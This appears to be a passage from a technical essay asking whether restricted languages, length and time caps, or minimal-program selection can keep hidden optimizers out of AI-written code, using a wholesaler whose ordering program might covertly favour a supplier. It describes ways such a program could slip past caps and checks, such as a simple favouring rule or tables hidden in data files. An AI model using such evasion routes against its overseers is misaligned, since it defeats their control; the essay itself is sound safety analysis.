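If the staff can't be sure of recognizing an optimizer, they could choose a language too weak to express a search. LOOP is far too strong to exclude search, but it does make some programs longer and others slower. A defender of the exclusion claim might hope that these effects fall mainly on optimizers.

### Longer programs

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that rewriting a program in a total language such as LOOP can make it longer by more than any computable amount. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are a number k and a function that an unrestricted program can compute with at most k symbols, but that a LOOP program needs more than f(k) symbols to compute.

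The proof for LOOP is short. For any number N, an unrestricted program can list every LOOP program of at most N symbols, run each one on the input 0, and return the largest result plus one. This program always finishes because every LOOP program halts. It returns the same number for every input, so a LOOP program can also compute it by repeatedly adding one. But no LOOP program of N symbols or fewer can, because the number is larger than all of their results on the input 0. The unrestricted program needs only a LOOP interpreter, a few lines to make the list, and the number N. If N is f(k), the program can contain the digits of k and instructions for computing f instead of N itself. For a large enough k, the whole program has fewer than k symbols.

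The same happens with much weaker languages, such as regular expressions, the patterns that text editors use for searching. Some C programs would become 10¹⁰⁰ times longer if rewritten as regular expressions (Veldhuizen 2006, *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*).

The program in the proof is short, but its LOOP version is very long because the program runs for an extremely long time. By the simulation theorem, LOOP can copy any program if it can calculate a limit on that program's running time. The copy consists of an interpreter with a step counter, the text of the original, and code that calculates the limit. The interpreter is the same for every program. LOOP can't write large numbers directly, but building them by repeated doubling takes at most four lines per binary digit, so the text of the original grows only by a fixed factor. Therefore, if the LOOP version has to be vastly longer than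 the original, any LOOP code that calculates a sufficient limit must also be vastly long.

A limit of 2^(2^n) steps takes only 15 lines of code to calculate, so Blum's theorem is not a serious problem for an optimizer that could finish on a real computer.

Writing a program directly in a restricted language, without an interpreter and a counter, can still be hard. Veldhuizen points out that anyone who rewrites an unrestricted program in LOOP step by step, and proves that each step preserves the program's behaviour, has in effect proved that the original always halts. No tool can therefore do this automatically for every program that halts. A step counter avoids the need for a proof, but the LOOP version may then stop before it reaches the answer. This difficulty works in favour of the wholesaler's staff, because the AI system that writes the program has to do the hard part and they only have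 to check the result.

The system could also write the program in an unrestricted language and supply a separate proof that it halts. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) notes that there is no limit to how much shorter a program can become when the proof is kept outside it. In the example above, the proof takes one sentence: the program runs finitely many LOOP programs, each of which halts.

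### Slower programs

One way to find the smaller of two numbers is to subtract 1 from each in turn until either reaches zero. For 1 and 1,000, this takes a single round. In 1991 Loïc Colson proved that primitive recursion can't match this method's speed. Moschovakis (2003), in *On Primitive Recursive Algorithms and the Greatest Common Divisor Function*, states that, as a consequence, any primitive recursive program for the minimum takes at least 1,000 steps either on the inputs 1 and 1,000 or on the inputs 1,000 and 1.

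The reason is that a primitive recursion counts through one number and can't stop early when the other reaches zero. To prove this, Moschovakis takes any primitive recursive definition and replaces each recursion that has a fixed count with that many copies of its body, repeating this until no such recursion remains. If the result contains no recursion, the program can only return a constant, or one of its inputs plus a constant, and the minimum is neither. Otherwise, some recursion counts up to one of the inputs, perhaps plus a constant, and takes at least that many steps, so the program is slow whenever that input is the large one.

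Real computers compare two numbers in a single instruction, so nobody needs the subtraction method. But Moschovakis shows that similar losses occur with a richer set of instructions. He allowed addition, subtraction, halving and comparison in one step each. With these instructions, Stein's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers in a number of steps proportional to their number of digits. Every primitive recursive program for the same problem takes a number of steps proportional to the numbers themselves on infinitely many inputs. For 12-digit numbers, that could mean a fixed fraction of a trillion steps instead of roughly a hundred.

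One extra instruction removes this loss. Andary, Patrou and Valarcher (2010), in *A representation theorem for primitive recursive algorithms*, added EXIT, which stops the program immediately. The minimum of X and Y then takes only as many passes as the smaller number:

```
RESULT = X
REST = Y
LOOP X
  REST = REST - 1
  IF REST = 0
    RESULT = Y
    EXIT
  END
END
```

Every program still halts, because leaving a loop early can only shorten a run. The language computes exactly the same functions as before. But Andary and colleagues proved that it can carry out any algorithm for such a function in time proportional to the algorithm's number of steps, as long as that number is a primitive recursive function of the input.

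Optimizers lose little efficiency without EXIT. The planner with two bounded loops has to try every plan anyway, and the chess search still avoids most of the computation it saves by pruning.

### Code without loops

Straight-line code has no loops, no recursion and no jumps back to earlier lines. Each line runs at most once, so limiting a program's length also limits its running time. A program of 10,000 lines takes at most 10,000 steps.

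A straight-line program that tries all the ten-move plans would need at least 10,485,760 lines, one for each use of its model. Backward induction would need at least 40,000 lines. A cap of 10,000 lines therefore excludes both, but not a search that looks three moves ahead, which uses the model only 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 times.

The language has to rule out two ways around the cap. The first is subroutine calls, because a few short subroutines that call each other can produce an enormous number of steps. The second is arithmetic on numbers of unlimited size. A program could start with 2 and square it 40 times, which gives a number with about 330 billion digits, and a single operation on such a number can do the work of billions of ordinary ones.

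Straight-line code is awkward for the wholesaler because a program for 1,000 products has to repeat the same lines 1,000 times, and each new product requires more lines. Straight-line code can still hide a trigger that depends on a difficult sum, so a short program isn't necessarily easy to analyse.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. It reads its input once, one symbol per step, so it always halts, in time proportional to the input's length.

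matklad gives an example of what finite automata can't do, which is to check whether a 1 has the same number of zeros on both sides. Suppose an automaton with fewer than a million states reads a million zeros. It must return to a state that it has already been in, perhaps after 700 more zeros. If the input contained another 700 zeros at that point, the automaton would end up in the same state and give the same verdict, although the two sides would no longer match. For the same reason, an automaton that reads one symbol for each crate can't check whether as many crates left the warehouse as arrived, once the numbers are large enough.

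In return, the recognition claim is true of finite automata for behavioural properties like the one that worries the staff, and checking is practical. To find out whether an automaton ever orders from the favoured supplier, the staff's checker can start from the first state, follow every entry in the table, and mark each state it reaches. With a million states and ten possible symbols, the table has ten million entries, which an ordinary computer can follow in a few seconds. The answer covers inputs of every length. Veldhuizen also cites a method for checking whether two automata always give the same answers, in time proportional to n log n for n states.

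These checks are fast only if the automaton's description lists every state. The planner that works in instalments needs 51 bits to store its progress, so it has 2⁵¹ possible states, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Nobody could submit a list that long, so the requirement excludes that search and any other search that needs that much memory.

But it still allows the vehicle's table of moves. An automaton with ten states, one for each number of moves left, can read the vehicle's position as its input symbol and look up the next move among the same 10,000 entries. So a finite automaton can store a policy even when it is too small to search for one.

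The notation can also make simple programs hard to read. A four-state automaton can recognize strings with an even number of b's and an odd number of a's. The regular expression Veldhuizen gives for the same strings is nearly 70 symbols long, and few people could tell what it does by reading it.

### Linear time and small budgets

The wholesaler could allow loops but require the program's work to be clearly linear, meaning proportional to the size of its input. The program might go through the stock list once and spend at most 100 steps on each product, which makes 100,000 steps for 1,000 products. matklad recommends making the proportion obvious in the code, because otherwise the program probably isn't linear. The wholesaler would also need to limit the steps per product, since a program that spends ten million steps on each product is still linear.

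A single pass can't try many combinations of orders. If evaluating an order means reading all its 1,000 lines, a limit of 100,000 steps allows only 100 trials. Blind search would then achieve fewer than 7 bits of optimization, less than the 8 bits shown by the order that favoured one supplier.

However, if the staff judge each line of an order separately, the program doesn't need blind search. In a single pass, it can choose, for each product, the order size that sends the most business to the favoured supplier without looking odd. A computing budget would exclude this only if it were too small for comparing even a few quantities per product, which would also prevent much of the program's legitimate work.

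### Limiting length and time together

A program can still store a long policy if only its running time is capped, or search for a long time if only its length is capped. This suggests that limiting how well a program can do requires capping both. The claim has not been established for AI systems, but there is a proof for a simple case.

Imagine N safes, each with its own random combination of b bits. A program receives the number of a safe and may try up to T combinations. If the program is L bits long and can open every safe, then

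L + N log₂ T ≥ N × b

apart from a small constant. To see why, suppose someone has the program and also knows, for each safe, which try succeeds. They can run the program, answer "wrong" until that try, and read off the combination. The program and the numbers of the successful tries thus describe all the combinations. The numbers take log₂ T bits per safe, and random combinations almost never have a description much shorter than the combinations themselves.

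For 1,000 safes with 40-bit combinations, the minimum lengths are:

| Tries allowed per safe | Minimum program length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 bits |
| 1,024 | 30,000 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20,000 bits |
| 2⁴⁰ | a few lines |

A program can come close to these lengths by storing the first part of each combination and searching for the rest. A program can open every safe with a cap of 20,000 bits and no time limit, or with a cap of 1,024 tries and no limit on length, but not with both caps.

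Cryptographers have proved a similar result about reversing a scrambled list. Suppose a procedure turns each of 2⁴⁰ numbers into one of the same 2⁴⁰ numbers, with no two giving the same result, and a program has to find which number produces a given result. It could store the whole list or try all the numbers. It could also follow the chains formed by applying the procedure repeatedly, store a checkpoint at every 2²⁰th number, and search between checkpoints, which takes about 2²⁰ entries and 2²⁰ steps. Andrew Yao showed in 1990 that if a program can only run such a procedure forwards, the size of its stored data times the number of steps it takes can't be much smaller than the length of the list.

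The inequality for the safes can also be written as b ≤ L/N + log₂ T, which has the same form as Hubinger and colleagues' estimate of how optimization is divided between training and search. A length cap limits how much a program can retain from training, and a time cap limits how much it can add when it runs.

These proofs depend on problems without any pattern. The formula for the best order size takes one line and a few steps, so no realistic pair of caps would exclude it. A program could also favour a supplier with a single rule, "choose this supplier whenever its price is within 2% of the lowest". The caps exclude difficult optimization, whether its purpose is good or bad, but allow easy optimization. They also have to cover any data files the program reads and anything it stores between calls, because the missing part of a table could otherwise be stored there.

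How much the wholesaler loses under a tight time limit depends on how good the shortcuts are. Finding the most valuable lorry load exactly took about 20 million steps. The approximate method needs only about 10,000 comparisons to sort the 1,000 crates, and its load falls short of the best by less than the value of one crate. A tight time limit would therefore lose the wholesaler little on this task, and it would hinder a hidden optimizer just as little.

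### The smallest or the fastest program

An alternative to setting a cap is to choose the smallest or fastest program that performs a task, in the hope that it will contain no unnecessary optimizer. Christiano's conjecture about minimal circuits is an example of this approach. Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit for a broad enough mixture of tasks might need to contain a search.

In the planning problem on the map with 1,000 positions, whether choosing the smaller program excludes search depends on how many moves ahead it must look. If the map has no regularities, a planner has to store where each of the 4,000 moves leads, along with 1,000 scores. At 10 bits per entry, this takes 50,000 bits, plus a few lines of code. The table of best moves takes 2,000 bits for each move of look-ahead, or 20,000 bits for ten moves. At ten moves, the table is both smaller and faster than the planner,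 so choosing either the smaller or the faster program would exclude search. Beyond about 25 moves, the planner is smaller but the table is still faster, so choosing the smaller program would keep the search.

The planner gains an advantage sooner when the map is more regular. If the positions form a grid, a few lines of code can replace the 40,000 bits that describe the possible moves, while the best moves may still follow no simple pattern.

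In any case, nobody can reliably find the smallest program. For LOOP programs, no procedure can always find the shortest one with the same outputs as a given program, because it could then also decide whether a program always returns 0, which is undecidable. Circuits with a fixed number of inputs allow an exhaustive search in principle, but there are far too many to check. There are about 10⁷⁵ ways to write down a circuit with ten inputs and 20 gates, where each gate combines two earlier signals in one of 16 ways.

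Penalizing size or running time during training favors smaller or faster programs, but doesn't guarantee the smallest or fastest one. Christiano's argument depends on the circuit being exactly minimal. If a daemon's deliberation adds 1% to the size of a circuit, a training process that ends with a circuit 5% above the minimum size could leave that deliberation in. Neither his conjecture nor the stronger version by Hubinger and colleagues appears to have a published proof or counterexample, and even a proof would not close the gap between the smallest program and the one that training finds.

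### Restricted languages in use

Linux's eBPF mechanism lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to inspect network packets. A program that hung there could freeze the whole computer, so eBPF includes a checker that examines each program before it runs.

*PRSafe* (Mahadevan, Takano and Miyaji, 2020) describes the checker's main restriction as a ban on loops, which forced programmers to write out every pass separately. The other drawbacks it lists are that the checker rejects many correct programs, handles programs with many possible paths poorly, and gives unclear error messages. Thirty IFs in a row can create more than a billion paths, although the checker can skip a path once it reaches a situation it has already approved.

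The kernel's developers had relaxed the ban by then. Since version 5.3, released in 2019, Linux has accepted a loop if the checker can follow it to its end before reaching its limit of a million examined instructions. In 2022 they added a function that repeats a piece of code up to 8,388,608 times without requiring the checker to follow every pass. Calls to this function can be nested, and three levels allow about 6 × 10²⁰ passes, which would take almost 19,000 years at a billion passes per second. These changes made the language more convenient, but its guarantee of halting no longer implied that a program would finish soon.

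Mahadevan and colleagues designed PRSafe, a prototype language, to make programming for eBPF easier. It is based on primitive recursion, which allows bounded loops and lets a function call itself only with a strictly smaller input. They intended it to produce code that the kernel's checker would accept and to give clearer error messages. In 2020 it was far from finished and supported only whole numbers and true-or-false values, so it had no convenient way to hold a packet or a stock list. They planned to use Z3, a program that checks logical conditions automatically, to make sure that the inputs of recursive calls get smaller. They compared PRSafe with other languages only qualitatively.

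Primitive recursion also suits a kernel poorly, because it guarantees that a program halts but sets no useful time limit. The kernel's checker or a step counter would still have to set that limit.

Interpreters for code written by AI models can include a step counter from the start. The interpreter in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building AI agents, runs a model's Python code with ordinary loops. The 2025 versions stopped a program after ten million elementary operations. That is too few for the planner that uses its model 10,485,760 times, but more than enough for backward induction. The count restarts with each new piece of code while variables keep their values, so the limit applies only to each call.

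These systems prevent a program from blocking the machine forever, and where the limit is low, users know the maximum resources a run can use. The kernel's checker also verifies that a program reads and writes only the memory it may use, which is easier when the checker can follow every path. This memory check probably prevents more damage than the loop limits, because it restricts what the program can affect.

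Programmers give up tasks that require weighing many combinations, such as scheduling deliveries or planning routes exactly. In practice, they often divide the work. An eBPF program might count packets and block suspicious ones, while an ordinary program outside the kernel analyses the counts and decides what to block next. The wholesaler could do the same with a filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose. A small restricted program would hold an unrestricted program's orders to fixed limits on price, quantity and each supplier's share. A hidden optimizer could still operate in the unrestricted program, but it could send only orders within those limits.
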